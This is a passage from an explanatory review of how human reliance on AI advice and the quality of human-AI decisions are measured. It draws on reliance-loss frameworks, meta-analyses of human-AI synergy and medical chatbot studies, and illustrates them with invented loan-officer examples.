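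The odds ratios do not really solve the problem of small numbers, though, because even with N in the formula, the evidence about automation bias still comes from the same eight files. If the officer had resisted wrong advice once more, the ratio would have fallen from 0.59 to 0.32.

### The objection from hindsight

All the labels so far depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that reliance should not be judged this way, because nobody knows when the decision is made whether the advice will prove right.

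Suppose that when the officer and the system disagree about salaried applicants, the system is right nine times out of ten, and nothing in the files distinguishes the tenth case. The sensible policy is then to follow the system every time. By the traditional labels, an officer who does so relies appropriately nine times and over-relies once, despite acting the same way for the same reasons in all ten cases. Guo and colleagues use a distinction that Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld drew in 2023 between this "outcome-graded" kind of judgement and a "strategy-graded" one. Under a strategy-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if following the advice was the better choice given what the person could know.

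Outcome grading also leads to a contradiction. The officer in the table was right in 66 files unaided and in 76 with advice, while the AI was right in 80. The officer would have done better by always following the AI, and so seems to have relied on it too little. But 15 of the officer's 24 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, so the officer also seems to have relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues note that the same pattern has appeared in several real experiments, where the team scored below the AI alone, yet accepting wrong advice accounted for most of the loss.

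The invented counts show where the contradiction comes from. In 12 of the 15 cases, the officer and the AI gave the same wrong answer, and the officer could have avoided the mistake only by rejecting both. These cases don't show which of the two the officer should have listened to. In the 30 cases where they disagreed, the AI was right 22 times and the officer's final answer was right 18 times, so the officer would have got four more right by always deferring to the AI.

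Guo and colleagues also criticize the traditional labels for counting all errors of reliance as equally bad, although choosing the AI over oneself hardly matters if both are about equally likely to be right. They add that the labels don't distinguish between two different failures. A person may misjudge how often the AI is right in general, or may know this well and still follow it in the wrong cases. Telling people the AI's accuracy might fix the first problem, but it would do much less for the second.

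### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

To separate these failures, Guo and colleagues start from the reliance level, which they write as a probability:

reliance level = Pr[final answer is the AI's | the AI's answer and the person's first answer differ]

They then imagine a rational decision-maker who must choose between the person's first answer and the AI's. This decision-maker sees everything in the file and knows how likely each answer is to be right in similar cases, but not which is right in this one. The appropriate reliance level is the share of disagreements in which this decision-maker would choose the AI's answer. A real person over-relies if their level is above the appropriate one and under-relies if it is below.

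The reliance level says how often a person follows the AI but not whether they choose the right occasions. Guo and colleagues therefore also compare payoffs, meaning the points or money that the decisions earn. They use four quantities:

- The rational baseline is the payoff from the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always keeping the first answer.
- The rational benchmark is the payoff of the rational decision-maker, who chooses case by case.
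- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best payoff anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The behavioural payoff is what the real person got.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that case-by-case judgement can add. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, divided by this gap. Discrimination loss is the mis-reliant benchmark minus the behavioural payoff, divided by the same gap.

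Suppose a second loan officer's first answer differs from the AI's in 100 files. Each file is a yes-or-no decision worth one point if right, so whenever the AI is wrong, the officer's first answer is right. The officer can see from the files that 60 of the applicants are salaried and 40 are self-employed. The AI is right in 80% of the salaried files but only 30% of the self-employed ones. The officer follows the AI in 80% of the files in each group.

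| Policy | Salaried files in which AI followed | Self-employed files in which AI followed | Reliance level | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0% | 40 |
| Always follow the AI | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100% | 60 |
| Best policy | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 76 |
| The officer | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 80% | 56 |
| Best policy at the officer's reliance level | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 80% | 68 |

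The best policy is to follow the AI on every salaried applicant, which earns 48 points, and to override it on every self-employed applicant, which earns 28. The benchmark is therefore 76 points, and the gap between it and the baseline of 60 is 16.

The officer's reliance of 80% is above the appropriate level of 60%. Even a perfect judge of cases would have to follow the AI on 20 self-employed applicants to reach 80%, and would score 68. Reliance loss is (76 − 68) / 16 = 8/16. The officer scored only 56 because they followed the AI equally often on both kinds of file. Discrimination loss is (68 − 56) / 16 = 12/16. The losses add up to 20/16, more than the whole gap, because the officer did worse than someone who follows the AI without reading the files.

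Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance covers adopting right advice but leaves out rejecting wrong advice. The objection applies to the reliance level when it is reported alone, but not to the full framework, which also measures discrimination loss. In the example, if the officer followed the AI in 60% of the files of each kind, the level would be exactly appropriate and reliance loss would be zero, but the score would be 52, even lower than before. Discrimination loss, now 24/16, would account for the whole shortfall.

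The example also shows that even the best policy can fall short of the ideal of 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Its RAIR is 80% (48 of the 60 cases in which the AI was right) and its RSR is 70% (28 of 40). By the traditional labels, it involves 12 cases of over-reliance and 12 of under-reliance, though nobody with the same information could do better. The officer's RAIR is also 80%, but the RSR is only 20%. The two fractions still identify the officer's problem well, and the framework adds a realistic ceiling to compare them with.

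### Three experiments measured again

Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from three published experiments, and in each the new measures changed or added to the original interpretation.

In one reanalyzed study, Bansal and colleagues gave online participants questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, along with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations of the advice helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so overall they brought no clear benefit. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations were making people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the best policy would have, but this reduced their payoff very little. Nearly all of the lost payoff was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when to follow the AI and when not to.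 A general warning to trust the AI less would have done little for these participants, because they needed help seeing which questions it was likely to get wrong.

The second experiment was Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the humans, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. Participants who learned the AI's accuracy did have a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its predictions, and the two groups had similar reliance loss. However, these losses are calculated by dividing by the small gap between benchmark and baseline, so modest differences in score can look like large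 losses.

The third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, compared the concurrent and sequential procedures by asking people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the right level without helping people choose when to rely on the AI.

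### What each view requires

The traditional view is the easiest for researchers to apply. Even under the concurrent procedure, an organisation with a usage log and an audit of its final decisions can sort its errors into those made by following wrong advice and those made by going against correct advice.

RAIR, RSR and the ratios of the dominance view all require every person to give a first answer in every case, before seeing the AI's advice. Without one, a researcher cannot classify the officer's refusal of the caterer. It was incorrect AI reliance if the officer had been leaning towards approval, but the appropriateness view has no label for it if the officer was going to refuse anyway.

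Guo and colleagues' framework requires people's first answers, the correct answers, a payoff for each outcome, and an estimate of how likely the person and the AI are to be right in each kind of case. The estimate is the hardest part. In their hypothetical experiment, 200 people each judge 20 defendants, which would give 4,000 decisions. Even with that many decisions, if every defendant's profile is different, the data contain no repeated cases from which to work out a probability.

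An analyst who treated each file as its own category would bring hindsight back in, because the imagined decision-maker would then know in which files the AI was right. In the invented example, the benchmark would rise from 76 to 100 and the gap from 16 to 40. The officer would appear to have missed 44 points when only 20 were attainable. Guo and colleagues call a figure calculated this way an upper bound. They get a lower bound by grouping similar cases and checking that the groups predict fresh data. Their main results for the three experiments use the upper bound, but they report that the conclusions held when they grouped the cases.

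The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's own or the AI's. This suits a decision to lend or refuse, but it suits an estimate of a van's value less well, since the officer may settle on a figure between the two. The framework does not yet distinguish discrimination loss that arises because people misjudge the AI from loss that arises because they misjudge themselves.

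None of these measures, as researchers usually apply them, includes the effort of checking the advice. Casolin and colleagues describe work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat over-reliance as a choice. In this account, people compare the effort of checking with the likely loss from accepting a mistake, and don't check if the effort is greater. Five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues supported this idea. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand, and people engaged with them more when good performance paid better. Someone who accepts a wrong label for a tweet may therefore have reasonably decided that checking it wasn't worth the time. A payoff could include the minutes spent on each file, but someone at the bank would have to decide how much a minute is worth compared with avoiding a bad loan.

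The hindsight objection seems decisive when judging whether one officer acted reasonably in one case. A bank that disciplines staff whenever they follow advice that turns out to be wrong will teach them to override good advice too. Outcome-based measures are much more defensible over many cases, because luck tends to even out. A researcher without enough data to estimate the benchmark can still learn a good deal from RAIR and RSR, as long as nobody expects either measure to reach 100%.

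### Where no answer is objectively right

The eight cases, RAIR, RSR and the traditional labels apply only to tasks that have a correct answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have developed these measures mostly for classification tasks, in which people accept or reject a single piece of advice. The output of generative AI often has no fixed correct answer, and users may value it differently. Researchers have barely begun to define appropriate reliance for such output.

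Some personal decisions have no answer that anyone could check, even years later. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied such decisions in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. For example, choosing between a close friend's birthday party and staying at home to prepare a work presentation set kindness to others against achievement.

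Three AI advisors replied to every dilemma, and the researchers used the questionnaire to tailor them to each participant. One advisor matched the participant's values in both decision and reasons, one in the decision only, and one in the reasons only. For someone who put kindness above achievement, the first recommended going to the party because being there shows that you care about your friend. The second also recommended going, but because it would be good for the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

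Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of choices they picked the advisor that shared only their reasons, in 31% the one that shared both their reasons and their decision, and in 29% the one that shared only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative to the option they already favour, as long as it starts from what they care about.

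That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it. The researchers inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire instead of asking what the person would do. Some participants who valued kindness more highly may have wanted to stay at home anyway, in which case the third advisor was agreeing with them. Also, no advisor differed from the participant in both decision and reasons, so the experiment can't show whether a different recommendation would have been attractive regardless of the reasons for it.

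The preference weakened when participants considered giving the same advisors new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. They could now also decline to use any advisor, and did so in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The 12% and 38% figures can be compared fairly because consulting and acting involved the same six situations, while drafting involved different ones.

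These figures measure which advisor people would choose, not whether they followed its advice or decided well. A later study could record what people intended to do, show them the advice and see whether they changed their minds. This would measure how much people relied on the advice, but not whether their reliance was appropriate.

Researchers would need another standard for that. Guo and colleagues' framework does not require the payoff to be accuracy, so a researcher could score each decision by how well it served values the person had stated in advance. But this score might do little to separate good decisions from bad ones, since in the study's own example an advisor could argue from kindness both for going to the party and for staying at home. Researchers could instead ask people afterwards whether they were glad of their decision. They would then have to choose when to ask, because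 someone who turns down a promotion to spend more time with their children may be glad of it in the first month and regret it in the third year.

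## Decision quality and what it is compared with

For most decisions at work, somebody could in principle find out which answer was right, but that doesn't settle how to measure the quality of the decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues use "decision quality" for any measure calculated from right and wrong decisions. The most common is accuracy, the share of decisions that are right. Accuracy works well when all mistakes are about equally serious, as in a quiz, but in lending, medicine and bail some mistakes are usually worse than others.

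### When accuracy rises and payoff falls

Say the invented bank earns 1,500 euros on a 15,000-euro loan that the customer repays, and loses 11,000 euros on one that goes bad. These figures would explain its 12% limit, because at a 12% chance of default the expected gain (0.88 × 1,500) and the expected loss (0.12 × 11,000) are both 1,320 euros. Now take 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default:

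| | Officers alone | Officers with AI | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good applicants approved | 750 | 840 | 900 |
| Defaulters approved | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 91% | 90% |
| Payoff in euros | 1,015,000 | 930,000 | 250,000 |

With the AI, the officers make 90 mistakes instead of 160, but the bank earns 85,000 euros less. They approve 90 more good applicants, which earns the bank 135,000 euros, but also 20 more who default, which costs it 220,000 euros. Approving every applicant is more accurate than the officers are without the AI, but earns the bank a quarter as much as they do.

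Payoff is the better measure when someone can put a price on each kind of mistake. That price depends on whose losses are counted. The bank loses 1,500 euros by refusing a good applicant, but the caterer who could not get a van as a result may have lost much more.

If people can't agree on how serious each kind of mistake is, researchers can still report the two kinds separately. Medical researchers do this with sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom a test or reader identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports that readers had a sensitivity of 83% unaided and 88% with AI, and a specificity of 93% in both cases. Readers with AI therefore found more of the fractures without raising more false alarms, although only three studies tested readers with AI.

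Keeping a person involved can also be justified when the AI is more accurate, if some errors do more harm than others. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the examples of radiology and bail, where people may be worth involving if they prevent a few rare but disastrous errors.

### Confidence, referral and fairness

How sure a person is matters when somebody else will act on it. Suppose the bank's head of credit rechecks only the files that officers mark as uncertain. An officer's confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the decisions they call "80% certain" are right. (Calibrated trust is about the system's performance, whereas this is about the person's own answers.)

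A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If two officers are each right in 80% of files, one who always claims 80% certainty scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and one who always claims 99% scores about 0.20. If the head of credit rechecks only low-confidence files, the second officer's mistakes will never be among them. The first officer is perfectly calibrated but not much more help, because giving the same 80% for every file doesn't show which ones to recheck.

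When a better-informed colleague or a further test is available, a person sometimes does best to give no answer. If a right decision earns one point, a wrong one loses four and a referral scores zero, an officer should decide only when more than 80% sure, because the expected score, p − 4(1 − p), is positive only when p, the probability of being right, is above 0.8. An officer who decides all of 100 files and gets 80 right scores 80 − 80 = 0. If the same officer refers the 25 hardest files, of which they would have got only 12 right, they get 68 right and seven wrong and score 68 − 28 = 40, despite making fewer right decisions. Researchers who score referrals also need to report how many cases people answered, since people can raise their accuracy by answering only the easy ones.

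When decisions distribute benefits or burdens among people, fairness is part of decision quality, and an average error rate can hide unfairness. Suppose loan officers refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants, among both the salaried and the self-employed. With AI advice, they refuse 4% of creditworthy salaried applicants and 16% of creditworthy self-employed applicants. If four in five creditworthy applicants are salaried, the overall refusal rate for creditworthy applicants falls from 10% to 6.4%, even though the rate for the self-employed rises.

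Choosing a standard of fairness is harder than noticing a gap like this one. Suppose the bank has the same error rates in both groups, refusing 10% of creditworthy applicants and approving 20% of future defaulters. If 5% of salaried and 20% of self-employed applicants would default, then about 1.2% of approved salaried customers default, compared with 5.3% of approved self-employed customers. Someone who thinks approved customers should be equally likely to default in both groups will object. The bank cannot meet both standards with these error rates, and more data won't determine which one it should prefer.

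### Time saved

Speed and satisfaction are separate outcomes from decision quality, because either can improve while decisions get worse. For example, an officer who doesn't read a file can finish it in one minute and may be more satisfied with the work. Schoeffer and colleagues' definition of decision quality excludes efficiency, possibly for this reason.

Saving time is a benefit even when decisions are no more accurate. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for clinical trials as accurately as people reading the charts by hand, in much less time. Measuring only accuracy would miss this benefit. The staff could screen more patients or go home on time, and seriously ill patients, who are harmed by waiting, could get a decision sooner.

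When AI advice makes decisions faster but worse, someone has to weigh the time saved against the loss in quality. If the advice saves the bank three minutes on each of 1,000 files, it frees 50 hours, worth 3,000 euros at an invented rate of 60 euros an hour. That is far less than the 85,000-euro fall in the bank's payoff.

A score that combines quality and speed can hide how much quality is traded for speed. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* divided an expert's quality score by completion time. Physicians took 479 seconds a case on average and scored 6.9, physicians with AI took 163 seconds and scored 21.6, and the AI alone took 86 seconds and scored 40.3. By this formula, an answer half as good in a quarter of the time scores twice as high, a trade few patients would accept.

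AI does not always save time. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of clinicians and found that they took 0.4 minutes longer on average with AI, with a confidence interval from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

### Good decisions and lucky ones

An applicant with a 30% chance of default is a bad risk for the invented bank, which loses an average of 2,250 euros on loans to such people (0.7 × 1,500 − 0.3 × 11,000). But seven times out of ten the customer repays, and the officer who approved the loan seems to have made a good decision. Psychologists call judging decisions by their results "outcome bias". A good decision is the one that the rational decision-maker in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* would make, based on the expected payoff rather than the result.

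Expected payoffs are usually estimated from records of how similar cases turned out, and those records may arrive late. A five-year loan takes five years to repay, so a bank may use missed payments in the first six months as an early sign of default. Such a sign is useful only to the extent that it has predicted the final result in past cases.

The bank never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of them. If the AI system is right that the caterer has an 18% chance of default, including the caterer in that sample would cost the bank 750 euros on average. A hospital can't withhold treatment at random to test estimates, but it can mix old cases with known outcomes into the day's work.

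Otherwise, evaluators ask experts. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three independent adjudicators judged whether physicians' diagnoses were right, and the majority decided. The adjudicators agreed closely (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). By their verdict, physicians listed a correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. Close agreement makes a panel's verdict more repeatable, but three doctors with the same training can make the same mistake. Experts who see the AI's recommendation before judging may also be grading only how well people followed it.

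If even experts can't name the right answer, an auditor can check how the officer decided, for example whether they opened the accounts and noticed the kitchen equipment. This is weaker evidence, since a careful person can still be wrong, but it is available on the day of the decision.

### Person alone, AI alone, or both together

After choosing a measure, researchers can compare the results of a person who has AI advice with those of the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of the two is better. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments that varied the task but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. The table shows two of these experiments, along with the invented loan officer who decided 100 files in the discussion of appropriate reliance.

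| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both | Gain over person | Gain over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |
| Invented loan files | 66% | 80% | 76% | +10 | −4 |

AI advice improved people's detection of fake reviews by 14 percentage points compared with working without it, but their final answers were still four points worse than the AI's own.

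Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" to mean that a person with AI decides better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" to mean that the two together decide better than either alone. Synergy is also called complementarity. In the table, it occurs only in the bird task. Schoeffer and colleagues define complementarity more loosely, as doing better than the AI alone. On their definition, a pair that classified 77% of the birds correctly would qualify, even though the person alone would have classified 81% correctly.

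In the loan files, the officer switched from a wrong answer to right advice in 13 files and from a right answer to wrong advice in three, and so got ten more files right than the officer would have alone. The officer also rejected wrong advice in five files and right advice in nine, and so got four fewer right than the AI alone. Complementarity requires beating both, so a person also has to correct more of the AI's mistakes than they add. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) bases its formal conditions for synergy on corrections of this kind, in both directions.

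A person and an AI can correct each other only where they make different mistakes. Both were wrong in 12 of the loan files, so even perfect choices between their answers would have produced only 88 right decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports research in which groups of several people and several AI systems diagnosed written cases most reliably, because people and AI made systematically different errors.

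In seven clinical case studies, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi found that when an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, this can reduce the corrections people make and so prevent synergy. They call this a "dominance trap".

The right comparison depends on which alternatives are available. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system should compare doctors with and without it. If a bank could let an AI decide small loans by itself, it should compare the AI alone with loan officers who use the AI, to find out whether the officers improve the decisions.

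A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, shows how much a model's apparent value depends on the comparison used. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a large language model and some with conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model on its own scored 16 points above the physicians who didn't have it. It therefore looks nearly useless when judged by how much it improved physicians' scores, but very good at this test when judged by its own score.

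### The meta-analyses

Vaccaro and colleagues published the best-known summary of such experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. They collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine different measures, they used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

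On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. They did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy.

The averages combine very different results for two kinds of task. In decision tasks, where people choose from fixed options, the effect relative to the better of the person or the AI alone was −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it was +0.19. The estimate for creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks include a lot of routine work that people can hand over to the AI, whereas in most decision tasks the person and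 the AI each make the whole decision and then have to reconcile their answers.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (+0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This fits the bird and hotel review results, but it remains a hypothesis because the experiments differed in many other ways.

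The result does not show that combining people and AI is a mistake. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reanalysed all 74 papers, attributes the negative average to experimental designs that take too little account of human learning. This is plausible, because someone who never finds out which answers were right has little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Measuring how much of the deficit this explains would require experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

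Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, though the analysis can't establish that the division was the cause.

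AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model checked 30 more. That agent agreed with 90% of the first decisions on which papers to consider and 83% of the final ones, and found no wrong numbers. These checks are too small to rule out many errors. The pooled effects also mix accuracy with creative quality and completion time, so 0.53 does not estimate how much people's decisions improved.

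In medicine, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu and colleagues) analysed 52 clinical studies and likewise found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI rarely outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Evidence on language models is still limited. Wang and colleagues could pool only two studies of diagnostic accuracy, and their confidence interval runs from a twelvefold reduction to a 33-fold increase.

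### Members of the public and medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested all three comparisons on people with no particular medical expertise. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked what kind of care each situation required, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants also named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

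The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

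A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so some of the information was lost before the person had any right advice to follow. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out information needed for a diagnosis, and in seven of those the person supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

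People lost more correct answers when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

The "AI alone" score measures what the models knew when given a complete description written under doctors' direction. This gave them an advantage over any chatbot used at home, where somebody has to decide which symptoms to mention, so the score doesn't represent a service the public could have used instead. The control group is the more useful comparison for a health service, although most people in it looked things up and so weren't unaided.

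Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and far more capable models have appeared since. A newer model might ask better questions and recover some of the missing information. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them will do better. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did, and their scores on the scenarios were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

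## How more reliance can lower decision quality

The last link in the chain from trust to better decisions is the assumption that people who rely more on a good AI system make better decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues examined this link mathematically. They start from a yes-or-no decision in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and either follows or overrides it, which gives four possible outcomes:

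| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows | Correct adherence (final decision right) | Wrong adherence (final decision wrong) |
| Person overrides | Wrong overriding (final decision wrong) | Correct overriding (final decision right) |

As shares of all decisions, the four add up to 100%, and two identities follow from the table:

AI accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overriding

final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overriding

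Subtracting one from the other gives:

final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overriding − wrong overriding

A person improves on the AI's decisions only by making more correct overrides than wrong ones. How often the person follows the AI does not determine whether they do.

### The range of possible accuracy

In Schoeffer and colleagues' example, an AI is right in seven decisions out of ten, and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations. The result depends on which three the person overrides:

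| Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 60% |
| 0 | 3 | 40% |

A usage log would show the same 70% agreement in every row.

Schoeffer and colleagues also work out the range of accuracy a person can reach, given how often the AI is right and how often the person follows it. Their accuracy is at most 100% minus the gap between how often they follow the AI and how often it is right, and at least the gap between how often they follow it and how often it is wrong. Someone who follows this AI 90% of the time must score between 60% and 80%. If the person in the top row of the table followed nine recommendations instead of seven, their accuracy would fall by at least 20 percentage points.

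Following a good system too rarely also lowers decision quality. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who follows it in 80% of cases or fewer can't do better than the AI alone, because they override at least 20% of its recommendations and at most half of those overrides can be correct.

Two changes to a system can also have the same effect on accuracy for opposite reasons. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow a random half of the 70% accurate AI's recommendations and so are right half the time. One kind of explanation makes them follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, but they override many other correct ones. Another kind makes them follow 90%, and the 10% they override are all correct. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

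### Random and informed overrides

A person who follows 70% of the AI's recommendations, but has no idea which ones are right, will follow 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Their expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. In general, for this AI:

expected accuracy = 30% + 0.4 × share of recommendations followed

The line keeps rising until it reaches 70%, the accuracy of someone who follows every recommendation. If an AI is right more than half the time, a person who overrides it at random would be right more often if they overrode it less.

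The line describes only people whose overrides are unrelated to whether the AI is wrong, so it isn't a general argument for more reliance. For example, a hypothetical loan officer ignores the bank's AI and is right in 80% of files, while the AI is right in 85%. If the two make their mistakes independently, they agree in 71% of files. Someone who followed the AI in a random 71% of files and overrode it in the rest would be right only 65% of the time. The officer does 15 percentage points better at the same rate of agreement because the officer's disagreements come from reading the files.

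Overrides in real workplaces can also contain useful information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied call workers at a child welfare hotline who used a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A calculation error made some of the scores they saw wrong. The workers were more likely to override a score when it was badly miscalculated, and their decisions matched the correct score better than the one they saw.

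In a small pilot, a person who beats the AI by luck can also appear to have useful information. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who follows seven of the ten recommendations, chosen at random, has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI. The chance is still about 31% over 100 decisions if the AI is right 60% of the time and the person follows 95% of its recommendations, again chosen at random.

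Schoeffer and colleagues look at all recommendations together, so their framework doesn't require anyone to give a first answer. Without that answer, the framework can't separate a person's own skill from their use of the advice, which is possible with a formula that includes the first answer.

### A formula for final accuracy

Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone, *a* the AI's accuracy alone, and *c* the share of cases both get right. Then only the AI is right in a share *a* − *c* of cases, and only the person in a share *h* − *c*. Let *f*<sub>R</sub> be how often the person follows the AI when only the AI is right (RAIR), and *f*<sub>W</sub> how often the person follows the AI when only the person is right (1 − RSR).

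Assume that people keep an answer that the AI shares. They then get three groups of cases right:

- all the cases that both got right, *c*
- the cases that only the AI got right and in which they switch, *f*<sub>R</sub>(*a* − *c*)
- the cases that only they got right and in which they don't switch, (1 − *f*<sub>W</sub>)(*h* − *c*)

Adding these up and simplifying gives:

final accuracy = *h* + *f*<sub>R</sub>(*a* − *c*) − *f*<sub>W</sub>(*h* − *c*)

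The calculation starts from the person's own accuracy, adds what they gain by accepting right advice, and subtracts what they lose by accepting wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* uses the same calculation for the simpler case where the person and the AI make mistakes independently, so *c* = *h* × *a*.

The formula applies to decisions with two options. With more, a person can rightly reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong one.

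### A trust campaign

Suppose the invented bank's officers, working alone, are right in 80% of files, the AI is right in 85%, and both are right in 68%. Only the AI is then right in 17% of files, and only the officers are right in 12%. The officers follow the AI in 70% of the files where only it is right, and in 20% of the files where only they are right. Their final accuracy is 80 + 0.7 × 17 − 0.2 × 12 = 89.5%, which is higher than either achieves alone.

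The bank then runs a campaign to raise trust in the system. Managers present its successes at workshops and ask officers to justify their overrides. Afterwards, officers follow the AI in 90% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. Here is the effect on 1,000 files:

| Before seeing the advice | Files | Final decisions right before the campaign | Final decisions right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
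| Both right | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| Only the AI right | 170 | 119 | 153 |
| Only the officer right | 120 | 96 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 895 | 845 |

When the officers' reliance level rises from 49% to 90%, their accuracy falls from 89.5% to 84.5%. They accept 34 more correct recommendations but give up 84 correct answers of their own.

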